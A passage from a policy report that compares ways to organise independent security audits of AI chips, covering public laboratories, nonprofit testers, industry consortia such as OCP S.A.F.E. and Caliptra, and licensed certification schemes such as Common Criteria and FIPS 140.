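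The rules protect the centre's judgement from industry much more than from the sponsor. Associated Universities, which ran Brookhaven National Laboratory for half a century, describe FFRDCs as an "extension of the government". The sponsor approves the work programme and usually supplies most of the money. It also reviews the agreement, normally at least every five years, and may let it lapse or choose another operator. The Department of Energy dismissed Associated Universities from Brookhaven in 1997, after radioactive tritium leaked from a reactor's fuel pool into the groundwater. The department had a good reason, and Brookhaven carried on under a new operator. But a director who is about to publish something unwelcome will know that the sponsor can replace the operator or let the agreement lapse.

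Under the Associated Universities plan, outside researchers could use the laboratory for free if they intended to publish. Their results would first go through a review and a compulsory waiting period to determine whether they belonged in the open literature or in a restricted channel. This process is sensible for a flaw in a missile's guidance chip, but it is a serious handicap for an auditor whose readers include foreign governments, especially since the plan would make a defence office the sponsor.

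Other parts of the plan also fit an independent auditor poorly. The laboratory would help companies bring chip production back to the United States, so it would promote some of the firms it certified. Manufacturers' staff would help write the standards and take part in red teams and reviews. They know things that outsiders do not, but no engineer should attack their own employer's chip on the public's behalf. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the plan's model, held the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme to famously high standards through strict personal control of its laboratories and contractors, but he was checking a programme he had built himself.

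Most of these problems come from the sponsor and the mission, and an FFRDC could have a different sponsor and mission. Associated Universities also runs the National Radio Astronomy Observatory for the National Science Foundation, and astronomers there routinely publish their work. A chip laboratory with a civilian sponsor, no duty to promote domestic industry and a fixed limit on publication delays would be considerably more independent than the one the papers describe, though it would still depend on one government for its existence.

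### Three laboratories outside the government

Three existing organisations show how differently a nonprofit tester can develop.

| | National Test Institute for Cybersecurity | Cyber Independent Testing Lab | Underwriters Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Switzerland, 2020, with support from the canton of Zug | United States, mid-2010s, by Peiter and Sarah Zatko | United States, 1894, by William Merrill with insurers' backing |
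| Present form | Nonprofit association | Nonprofit | Listed company under a nonprofit's control, with separate nonprofits for standards and research |
| Main money | Cantonal grants, with some shared-cost projects | Grants | Manufacturers' fees |
| Staff | A small test team, with managers on contract | A very small team | About 15,000 in the listed company |
| Who chooses the targets | Mostly the institute | The laboratory | Mostly the manufacturer |
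| Published output | Test reports and vulnerabilities | Large comparisons of software | Standards and lists of certified products |

The Swiss institute NTC comes closest to an auditor that nobody hires. Its articles of association, the *Vereinsstatuten* (2022), originally gave its purpose as testing connected hardware and software on behalf of companies and public bodies, whatever the maker or country of origin. In practice NTC chose what to test, including TikTok, hospital information systems, electric car chargers and children's smartwatches. The members changed the stated purpose in February 2025 to match this practice, according to Kanton Zug's *Abklärungsaufträge der ersten Sitzung der ad-hoc-Kommission betreffend Cybersicherheit* (2025), a set of answers to a committee of the cantonal parliament. They were also concerned that the old wording might lead donors to think NTC had paying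 clients and didn't need donations.

In one project, security officers from the federal, cantonal and local governments helped select two open-source programs that public offices use widely: TYPO3, which manages websites, and QGIS, which handles maps. NTC searched both for vulnerabilities between November 2024 and June 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a federal agency, passed the findings to the developers and coordinated publication. NCSC's *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities in open source software* (2025) reports eight vulnerabilities in TYPO3 and its extensions, one of them critical, and six in QGIS. The developers fixed all the relevant ones within the 90-day deadline, and NTC published its test reports.

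A chip laboratory could copy this division of labour, in which one body looks for faults and another manages their disclosure. The work would be harder than it was for TYPO3, whose source code anyone can read and whose developers welcomed the help. A chipmaker could repair firmware within 90 days, but if the fault were in the silicon, the laboratory would have to warn buyers who had no fix to install.

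NTC is less separate from the state than its choice of targets suggests. The Canton of Zug's commercial registry entered NTC in December 2020 with an address care of the canton's finance department. NTC's five members, the canton and four private individuals, have one vote each. The canton's finance director is also NTC's president. Changing the statutes or dissolving the association requires a unanimous vote, so the canton can block either. The canton's finance department also receives a copy of every supplier's invoice, with contractors' hours broken down into quarters.

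None of this is evidence that the canton has influenced a test, and a small canton has little at stake in the security of TikTok. The same arrangement would raise much more concern if the US Secretary of Commerce chaired a laboratory that tested the mechanisms in an export rule.

A smaller concern is that contractors could have conflicts of interest. A private company manages NTC's office, and NTC's project leader, co-founder Raphael Reischuk, is a partner at the technology firm Zühlke, which bills NTC for his time. This arrangement lets the testers concentrate on testing, but a chip laboratory that adopted it would need to know whether its contractors also worked for chipmakers.

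NTC's finances are the clearest warning. The canton of Zug promised up to 7.55 million Swiss francs to build the institute and assumed that client work and federal money would fund it from 2025. Building it took longer than planned. In August 2024 the cantonal government concluded that NTC would probably have to close without the last 2.2 million francs, and paid the money early. NTC's own rules forbid it to compete actively with private firms, which keeps commercial pressure out of the laboratory but cuts off the most obvious source of income. According to the canton, NTC cannot seek out projects, and it may test for authorities and operators of critical infrastructure only where they need strict independence.

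The canton has since proposed up to 80 million francs over 25 years for joint research by NTC and ETH Zurich, a federal university. Kanton Zug's *Kantonsratsbeschluss betreffend Finanzierung einer langfristigen Forschungszusammenarbeit* (2026) contains the text as it stood after its first reading in the cantonal parliament on 1 July 2026. Under the proposal that went to the committee, NTC would receive at most one million francs a year. It would hire three or four more testers from 2027 to examine the security of AI applications and the compatibility and reliability of the hardware they run on. The budget includes 110,000 francs a year for equipment, including servers and desks. That may be enough for attacks on purchased devices, but it would not equip a laboratory to image advanced chips.

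NTC also has no power to order a repair or a recall. NCSC's *Federal Council to strengthen cyber resilience of digital products* (2025) stated that Switzerland had no clear security requirements for digital products and announced a bill that would lay the groundwork for import and sales bans. Until such a law exists, NTC depends on publicity and manufacturers' goodwill.

### Testing at scale without permission

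The Cyber Independent Testing Lab reached far more products than NTC with a much cheaper method. Its founders were Sarah Zatko and Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had managed research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its early funders included DARPA and the Ford Foundation. The laboratory's software reads finished program files, so it needs neither source code nor the maker's consent. It looks for standard protections that a careful developer would switch on, such as random memory addresses, which make it harder for an attacker to find a target.

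In 2019 the laboratory published a survey of more than three million program files in the firmware of 22 makers, mostly of home routers and similar devices. The files spanned about 15 years, and the researchers found little sign that makers had become more careful. No laboratory could have produced that result by attacking devices one at a time. But the method only shows whether protections are present, and a program can have all of them and still contain a serious flaw or a deliberate backdoor.

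Something similar would be a good early project for a chip laboratory. Software could scan firmware from many makers for missing protections, outdated components or weak rules on updates. The results would help buyers compare products and help the attack team decide where to start, but the scans would not detect trojans in the silicon. The Zatkos' laboratory seems to have published little on that scale since 2019, which suggests that a grant-funded project can be fragile when it depends on a few people.

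### From fire insurance to the stock exchange

Supporters of independent testing most often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Electric lighting was new when Chicago held its World's Fair in 1893, and a young engineer, William Merrill, came to the city to inspect electrical installations for insurers worried about fire. He opened a small laboratory with their support in 1894, and it took the name Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidy.

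The arrangement worked because insurers lost money whenever a faulty product burned down a building. They had a reason to want strict tests, and enough influence over builders and shopkeepers to make UL's mark valuable. Manufacturers paid for tests because some products were hard to sell without the mark.

Most of these conditions do not hold for chip trojans. Insurers can estimate how much a safer lamp will save because fires are common, but nobody has a comparable record of chip trojans. Insurers also have little reason to fund the search for trojans if they will not cover much of the damage. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging attacks by states, and a state is the most likely source of a trojan in an advanced chip. Insurers have more reason to fund audits for ordinary firmware flaws, which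 criminals also exploit.

UL remained a nonprofit for over a century, although it relied on fees from the companies it tested. In 2012 it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit subsidiary. That company, now called UL Solutions, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that writes UL's standards, sold some of its shares in the company for more than $900 million and kept control through its voting rights.

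The sale gave the nonprofit side far more money than most standards bodies have. It also means that the organisation that writes the standards owns a large stake in a business that sells tests against them. Outside investors now share in that business's profits, which nobody could do when it was a nonprofit. This does not prove that UL's tests have become laxer, and a laboratory that regularly approved dangerous products would soon damage trust in its own certification mark. But a founder who wants a chip laboratory to stay nonprofit should write that into its charter, with a rule against selling or transferring the testing business.

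UL's international business caused its next difficulty. In December 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, chose UL Solutions as lead administrator of the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected household products such as cameras. In June 2025 the FCC's chairman opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China, where it had test sites and a joint venture with a state-owned firm. UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025.

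The inquiry concerned the company's business ties, and having a nonprofit owner with most of the votes did not prevent it. Testing firms open offices in China because the factories are there, and most chip auditors would face the same pressure. A laboratory that wants to be credible in Washington may therefore have to turn down work that a commercial tester would consider routine. Beijing could likewise object to a laboratory that depended on Pentagon contracts.

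### A standard-setter, a laboratory or both

A nonprofit can also influence testing without doing any itself. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of companies building the most advanced AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI works on audit standards and policy but has no plans to perform audits. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do that.

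At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include foundations, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of AI developers below executive level. A paper by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is some outside testing with limited access, which is roughly what AI companies already allow. Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

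Because AVERI sells no audits, it has no audit customers to please and can criticise an auditor without attacking a competitor. It also needs no expensive laboratory. But its influence depends on others demanding audits. Brundage hopes large customers, insurers and investors will insist on them even if governments do not. AVERI's funding from an insurer suggests some interest, but this is far less than the influence fire insurers had over builders.

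A body of this kind would be useful for chips. It could specify how many samples a laboratory must test, how much effort an attack team must make and which results the laboratory must publish. Certificates from different laboratories would then mean roughly the same thing. NSA's assurance levels address some of the same issues, but for military systems.

Good standards need evidence that only a laboratory can supply. A committee writing a rule for chip imaging in 2023, straight after the first Bochum trial, would probably have concentrated on clean rooms and sharper pictures. Laboratories could have met that rule in full and still missed swaps between look-alike cells. Location checks are at an even earlier stage.

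Chips therefore need both, and the laboratory should come first. It could begin with firmware surveys and attacks on purchased devices, publish its methods, and leave formal standards until other laboratories had repeated the work. A separate board that includes buyers and outside researchers should then take over the standards, because a laboratory that owns the standard will be slow to admit that its test has failed. Before Switzerland had NTC, it considered an arrangement with even more separation. *Check the security of networked devices*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes an institute that would organise and authorise tests but work with recognised outside laboratories. That saves the cost of equipment, but it requires capable laboratories, and few can take apart an advanced chip.

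Designing the mechanisms is another separate job. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts a Hardware AI Governance Lab, which plans to turn policy ideas into chip designs and early prototypes. The lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026. It describes no programme of chip audits, so someone else would have to test its designs.

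## The case for an industry consortium

Companies set up and run a consortium together, so chipmakers can be members from the start, whereas a nonprofit has to persuade them to share their design files. The chipmakers' engineers wrote the firmware and know where earlier versions failed. Chip companies have pooled money before, as in the research consortium SEMATECH.

Large customers can join too. A cloud company that buys thousands of chips can use its next contract to refuse any device that nobody has reviewed, without waiting for a law. That refusal is likely to worry a chipmaker more than a critical report from a nonprofit.

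A shared review also saves money. Bryankel (2023) explained in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that many data-centre operators were hiring outside experts to audit suppliers' firmware, and that the results usually stayed with the operator that ordered them. If five customers each want a review of four firmware releases a year, the maker has to support 20 reviews instead of the four that a shared system needs. Smaller buyers, who could not have paid for an audit, can also read the results.

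### How a S.A.F.E. review works

In October 2023, Microsoft and Google launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme with the Open Compute Project (OCP), a foundation through which data-centre operators and equipment makers share hardware designs. OCP approves private security firms as reviewers rather than running a shared laboratory, and the device's maker chooses and pays one of these firms.

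The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets the rules for approving reviewers. A technical advisory committee judges applicants mainly by their sample reports, which should describe the flaws they found and explain why others probably do not exist. New reviewers serve a one-year probation. Later approvals last one to three years, and the committee can withdraw them at any time, for example if a reviewer endorses firmware with a password written into the code. No reviewer may be under the control of a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells ways to exploit vulnerabilities. In June 2026 the security firm ivision (2026) announced that it was one of ten approved reviewers.

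The large buyers lead the programme. The three contacts on the foundation's page, Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E*, work for Google and Microsoft.

Reviewers see far more than a laboratory that buys its chips from a dealer does, because the maker gives them internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. A Scope 1 review covers the firmware's source code, including the part fixed permanently in the chip. The reviewer looks for leftover debugging access, weak cryptography and ways around the check that stops unauthorised firmware from loading. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of a device, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe examples from their work at NCC Group, an approved reviewer. In one device, an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area would have let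 one exploit the other. In another case, the team tried to bypass the firmware check by disturbing the main chip, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a reviewer's sales page, Scopes 2 and 3 also cover the code that describes the chip's logic. Reviewers score physical weaknesses using a method from smart-card evaluation, which adds up the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. An attack team at a public laboratory would want to publish a similar estimate.

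None of the S.A.F.E. review scopes requires comparing the finished silicon with the layout, so a review would not detect a trojan added at the foundry. The public report gives a hash of the reviewed firmware, but the framework does not require the reviewer to build that firmware from the source code. Unless the reviewer does so, a buyer knows which version the report covers but has no independent proof that the binary matches the source code.

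The programme handles updates better because the reviewer of a new release examines only the changes and their side effects. IOActive expects this to cut code-review effort by 75 to 90%. That is a seller's forecast, but even half the saving would make it much easier to review every release.

### What the public learns

The maker receives a detailed report, which normally stays confidential. The public can see the scope of the review and a short, digitally signed summary that lists each flaw and its severity score. But Kondziela and colleagues explain that these are published only if the maker asks. The maker can also withhold a flaw that needs time to fix, usually for up to 90 days, or delay the whole report. A buyer who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the device was never reviewed or had a review that went badly.

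OCP lists a device as "S.A.F.E. approved" once it has the report, but a review has no pass mark, and the report may describe flaws that the maker has not repaired. The label means only that a competent outsider has examined the device, so buyers still have to read the report to learn what the outsider found.

AMD was among the first chipmakers to take part. It prototyped a public summary for its MI300X, an AI accelerator. SK hynix published a summary for a storage drive, and Intel planned a demonstration. Open Compute Project did not name Nvidia among the participants at the launch. AMI (2025) later described itself as the first independent firmware company approved under the programme, and the trade magazine Pipeline carried an announcement that SK hynix had completed an evaluation of a newer drive. The public record for AI chips is modest, although makers may have had other devices reviewed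 without publishing anything.

OCP has since given buyers a way to demand publication. Its S.O.L.I.D. standard, set out in *Requirements* (Hummel, January 2026), requires a S.A.F.E. review, a published summary, and protection against loading old firmware with known flaws. Before that, each buyer had to work out which security features to ask for, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes one reviewer's services. A product can meet the standard and still have vulnerabilities, and the buyer decides whether they matter for its purposes. The standard has force only if buyers write it into their contracts.

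### Why card networks can enforce their rules

Payment cards have a similar system with much stronger enforcement. Six card networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa) own EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards and certifies the security chips inside them. The PCI Security Standards Council, which card networks founded in 2006, approves payment terminals and sets rules for protecting card data.

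| | S.A.F.E. | EMVCo, for card chips | PCI Council, for terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the testers | OCP's advisory committee | EMVCo | The council |
| Who hires them | The device maker | The chip maker | The terminal maker |
| What the result is | A signed report with no pass mark | A certificate | An approval |
| What the public sees | Scope and summary, if the maker agrees | A list of certified products | A list of approved devices |
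| Who can refuse a device | Individual buyers | Card networks | Card networks and their banks |

The card networks, rather than either payment body, impose fines and exclusions through their contracts. A bank that wants to process Visa payments has to accept Visa's rules, and it passes the relevant ones on to the shops it serves. A shop with a forbidden terminal can face charges or lose the ability to take cards. Every card payment also passes through a network, which can decline it.

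The networks can be strict because their main business is processing payments, and they lose little if a terminal maker fails a test. Somebody also has to cover the losses from fraud. From October 2015, US card networks generally moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, the shop's or the card-issuing bank's, had not adopted chip technology. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The figure excludes online fraud, which the chip does not prevent, but it suggests that companies invest in security when they would otherwise pay for the losses.

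Most of these conditions do not hold for AI chips. An accelerator can usually keep running without authorisation from a network, and a dormant trojan causes no loss until someone uses it. When the best accelerators are scarce, a buyer that rejects them may lose its place in the queue to a less demanding competitor.

The closest equivalent in computing is Microsoft's control over the software that starts a machine. Secure Boot blocks start-up software that lacks a signature the machine recognises. Most devices ship with Microsoft's signing scheme, according to the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), and software that fails the company's tests receives no signature. Pratishtha (2025) announced in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* that from October 2025 most outside companies seeking a signature would also need a yearly audit by a Microsoft-approved reviewer.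 According to IOActive, the audit must be a S.A.F.E. review at Scope 1 or higher.

A supplier cannot easily ignore this signing rule, because machines with the usual settings will not run unsigned start-up software. But the rule covers only the small programs that help a computer start, including those stored on plug-in cards, and not the firmware that an accelerator runs internally. Owners can also change which signatures their machines accept.

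### Caliptra, an open block inside closed chips

A data centre could check chips itself if each one could prove which firmware it was running. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra to provide this proof. It is a root of trust, a small block of circuitry that starts before the rest of the chip and checks what loads afterwards.

Code fixed in the silicon first checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra then records hashes of the firmware that other parts of the chip will run, and signs these records with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip. The data centre operator can request the signed records and compare the hashes with those in published S.A.F.E. reports. If a hash does not match any reviewed version, the operator can keep the machine off its network.

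Chip companies compete on speed, but they have little to gain from each inventing a secret way to start a chip. The CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the Caliptra project, lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia in sessions related to Caliptra and its processor core at OCP's October 2026 summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). One session covers better public tests for version 2.2, which Google, Microsoft and the nonprofit lowRISC helped develop.

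Anyone can inspect Caliptra's firmware and the code that describes its logic, and this openness has already been useful. A public S.A.F.E. audit by NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities that expert designers at several leading technology companies had missed or not yet fixed. The Caliptra team addressed them before the report came out.

Most of the chip remains closed, however. A company that adopts Caliptra still supplies the block's memory, the storage for its secret and its connections to the rest of the chip. The main processors, their firmware, the chip's layout and the foundry's cell library can all stay proprietary. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that makers must complete a trademark audit before claiming to use Caliptra. The audit should discourage companies from altering the block and keeping the name, but an honest maker can still receive altered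 chips from its foundry. Reading the open code would not reveal such a change, nor would it have revealed the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues made in the layout of an open-source core.

A consortium could narrow this gap if its members gave an audit laboratory only the layout of the Caliptra block. Members would reveal much less than if they shared a full layout, and the laboratory would have far fewer cells to examine. If the block had one million cells and the laboratory matched the original Bochum false-alarm rate, it would have about 330 false alarms to check, which is feasible for a small team. Newer manufacturing processes would probably raise that number.

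### Who should vote on the test

Companies that write the test for their own products may choose one they can pass. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the main US electrical code, voted on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe producers recruited 230 people, including the wife of one company's sales director, to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producer Allied Tube could not claim immunity from antitrust law for this campaign. The association's open membership made it easier for one side to pack the meeting.

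Chipmakers could quietly protect themselves by leaving out a test that their products would fail. Publishing the criteria helps because outsiders can see what is missing. S.A.F.E. publishes its criteria, and they don't include imaging of finished chips. This omission may be innocent, since imaging is expensive and firmware flaws are much more common than known trojans. But nobody outside the industry is guaranteed a vote on adding it.

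A chip consortium would have chip makers among its members, so outsiders need voting seats on its board. The PCI Council has a board of advisers from the wider payments industry, but the card networks make the final decision. Advice may be enough there when the networks do not depend on selling the devices being tested.

Suppose the board has 15 seats: five for buyers, four for chipmakers and six for outsiders such as academic researchers and consumer groups. Making a test stricter takes a simple majority of eight votes, and making it weaker takes ten. The buyers and chipmakers together have only nine votes, so they cannot weaken a test without at least one outsider. The chipmakers cannot block a stricter test if everyone else wants it. Fixed seats for each group prevent a company from packing the vote with new members.

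Some buyers are also makers. Google and Microsoft buy accelerators but also design their own. If two of the five buyers voted as chipmakers, the makers' side would have six votes. Those six could block any stricter test if every change required ten votes. If stricter tests needed only a simple majority, the other nine members could still pass them.

Buyer-led voting works best when buyers want the same thing as the public. A cloud company has good reason to look for trojans in the chips it buys, because they threaten its business. It has much less reason to want a demanding test of a location check, or of a meter that counts its calculations for an AI treaty, since those features would let others inspect the company. Its purchasing power could then push chip makers towards weaker features. A government would have to set the requirements for these features and make the final decision on whether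 they work, even if the consortium's reviewers examined the firmware.

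## The case for private laboratories licensed under a public scheme

A licensing scheme would give the government the final decision on certification from the start. A public body writes the rules, checks the reports of accredited private laboratories and signs the certificates. The chipmaker picks a laboratory from an approved list and usually pays its bill.

Most formal security certification already works this way, mainly because the model needs few public employees. A state that wanted to attack every new smart-card chip itself would have to buy lasers and microscopes and compete with industry for the people who can use them. Under a licensing scheme, the laboratories make those investments, and they can hire more staff when demand grows without waiting for a parliament to approve the money.

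Governments create much of the demand for testing through their own purchases. US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption must use products that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US and Canadian governments run together. Lawlor (2025) counted 23 accredited laboratories worldwide in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a conference talk from the testing company Lightship Security.

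Competition also helps the chipmakers, who can leave a laboratory that is slow or careless with secrets. They can't as easily choose one for its leniency, because an official who earns nothing from the sale reads the report and can send it back. A laboratory that cuts corners risks its licence, which is worth more than any one customer. Evaluators have sometimes missed flaws in chips that were then certified, but these safeguards still offer more protection than a private test that nobody reviews.

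### One security chip through Common Criteria

Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Suppose a company has designed a new chip for passports and bank cards and wants a German certificate for it.

The company first writes a security target, which identifies the exact version under evaluation, the attacks it should resist and the features that resist them. Makers of smart-card chips usually start from a shared template called a protection profile. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and another chipmaker wrote the main one, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified it in 2014. The wording of the security target matters as much as the tests, because the certificate covers only the claims made there.

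The company also picks an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level requires more evidence and a deeper examination, but not more security features. Companies usually aim for level 5 or 6 for security chips, with an extra requirement that the chip resist the most capable class of attacker.

Next, the company hires a laboratory that BSI has approved and applies to BSI, which follows the work from then on. The evaluators read the design documents and code, repeat some of the company's tests and add their own. They also visit the sites where the chip is designed and made to check, for example, who can access the design files and how rejected chips are destroyed. If they find a problem, the company can usually fix it and try again. Products that never pass tend to drop out of the process without a public announcement.

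The laboratory then attacks the chip and scores each successful attack with the points method that S.A.F.E. reviewers also use. It scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it, because an expert might need months and an expensive laser to find the right spot on a chip, and then publish instructions that a student could follow in a day. To meet the strictest requirement, the chip must have no practical attack that totals less than 31 points. A chip would therefore fail if a practical attack scored 20 points for discovery and 9 for repetition.

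After the testing, BSI reviews the laboratory's report, questions the evaluators and can ask for more work. If it is satisfied, it issues the certificate and publishes a summary report, along with a version of the security target. The full evaluation report stays confidential.

This process typically takes about a year for a new chip, and considerably longer for a difficult one. Laboratory fees can reach several hundred thousand euros, on top of the cost of the company's own preparation. These figures are rough because the contracts are private. The EU's 2017 proposal for its Cybersecurity Act put the cost of a German certificate for a smart-meter gateway, the box that connects household meters to the network, at more than €1 million. Even that would be a small expense for a company that sells AI accelerators. A year's delay would matter far more, since the leading makers now release a new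 generation about once a year.

### The European version and recognition abroad

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, an EU-wide version of Common Criteria that has applied since February 2025 and replaces the national schemes. It has two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". Private certification bodies can issue certificates at the "substantial" level. A passport chip would normally need the "high" level, where a national authority issues the certificate or authorises another body to do so. Certificates last up to five years, and their holders must monitor for new vulnerabilities during that time.

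The scheme is still changing. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes new rules for accrediting certification bodies and laboratories. A second amendment, adopted in December 2025, covers certifying whole product series and "assurance continuity", meaning what happens to a certificate when the product changes. Both would matter for AI accelerators, which come in families and need frequent firmware updates.

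Every EU country recognises an EUCC certificate. Outside the EU, recognition depends on the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has more than 30 member countries but does not include China. Since a revision in 2014, members have had to accept each other's certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 where they have agreed on a common protection profile. A US agency would therefore have to credit a German level 6 certificate only up to level 2, which does not cover the most demanding attacks.

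Mutual recognition saves companies from repeating basic tests in friendly countries, but it is weakest for the hardest tests and between rival states. That is a serious limit for a laboratory meant to support AI treaties. A chip scheme would need its own agreement on recognising results from the hardest tests, and probably a way for each side to repeat the other's test attacks.

### When testing outgrows review

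Validation under the Cryptographic Module Validation Program can be slow and expensive. The programme covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage keys. According to Lawlor, a laboratory needs two to four months to test a typical module at the lowest security level, but in 2025 the whole validation took about a year because of queues. The 23 laboratories were sending their reports to a programme with roughly 15 people. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a validation can easily cost more than $200,000, including laboratory, consultancy and government fees.

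Licensing more laboratories would have lengthened the queue for review. Suppose laboratories submit 30 reports a month and the reviewers can finish 20. The backlog grows by ten a month, reaching 240 after two years. A report that arrives then will wait a year before anyone opens it, however quickly the laboratory produced it.

The real waits were longer. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that guides companies through the process, gives an average of 728 days in May 2024 for modules under the newest standard, up from 647 the previous October. In that time, a company could have replaced the product it had submitted. Only 19 modules had completed validation under that standard.

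In June 2024 the programme began to issue interim certificates to shorten the queue. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), a notice from the testing laboratory atsec, explains that these lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance, because the reviewers examined the modules less rigorously. With too few reviewers, buyers thus lost some of the second check that justifies a public scheme. Lawlor did not think the interim certificates had shortened the process much.

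Conditions have since improved a great deal. Early in 2026, the programme's manager, David Hawes, put the backlog at about six months, though the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that his part of NIST had lost about 89 employees in a year, and that Hawes said the progress had come "in spite of the loss".

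By 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules, down from 236 in September 2025. It gave details for 174 of the 182. The table counts those 174 by stage, using the descriptions in NIST's *Modules In Process*.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the government's fee | Laboratory and billing office | 2 |
| Correcting problems from a first check | Laboratory | 15 |
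| Waiting for review | Government | 12 |
| In review | Government | 72 |
| Answering the reviewers' comments | Laboratory | 50 |
| Checking those answers | Government | 20 |
| Final check | Government and laboratory | 3 |

Eight of the 12 modules waiting for review had been at that stage for less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited since 2025, and the list doesn't include the reason. Two Amazon modules show how much the wait has shortened. One joined the list in December 2024 and waited 481 days for its review, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that archives certification records. Sec-certs also records that the other joined in June 2026 and waited 25 days.

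Most of the remaining delay comes after the review begins. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May and hoped for full validation before the end of the year. Six months later, the government was still checking answers to its comments.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from efficiency and how much from lighter reviews. Lawlor reported a plan for "focused reviews" of some modules, such as simple software. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising change, in which laboratories submit evidence in a structured format that software can process. This would suit firmware matching on chips, because software can easily compare hashes. It would help less with attack testing, where the reviewer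 has to judge whether the laboratory tried hard enough.

Even a short queue is awkward for a product that changes often. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced a certificate for version 1.0.0 of the cryptographic module in Go, a widely used programming language, when the module's next version was already on the government's list. Customers who needed a certificate had to keep using the older version. Buyers of AI accelerators would likewise have to choose between certified firmware and newer firmware that fixed a flaw.

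Before it licenses many laboratories, a chip scheme should therefore work out how many reports its public reviewers can handle. A fee on each report could pay for more reviewers as the work grows, provided the agency is free to hire them. The government should also publish its waiting times, as NIST does, so that everyone can see when the reviewers fall behind.

### State laws on auditing AI developers

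Three state laws signed in 2026 apply parts of this model to American AI developers. They concern the companies and their AI systems, not the chips.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July, will require developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois based much of its law on safety laws in California and New York, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of those laws requires such audits.

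Two new California laws deal with AI auditors. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that will assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill, says that the state's Government Operations Agency will direct the framework and that the organisations will have to show suitable expertise. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

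The registry may have little work at first. According to a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that a state law requires. If the final text kept that definition, the standards would apply to few audits of advanced AI until California required them.

Illinois has created demand for audits, and California has begun to decide who is qualified to carry them out. Common Criteria needs both demand and qualified auditors, as well as a certification body to review each result. A state that only registers auditors avoids the cryptographic programme's queue, but readers of an audit have to trust the auditor alone. The Chip Security Act could create demand for chip audits, but Congress would still have to name someone to license the laboratories and review their reports.

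### What an AI accelerator would need

Smart-card chips suit this kind of certification because they are small and do few things, so a laboratory can examine most of the design. An H100 is much larger, has several internal processors with their own firmware, and shares its package with stacks of memory. A full evaluation at level 6 would probably be unaffordable or out of date by the time it finished. The maker would be more likely to seek a certificate for one small block, such as the Caliptra root of trust, leaving the rest of the accelerator outside the evaluation.

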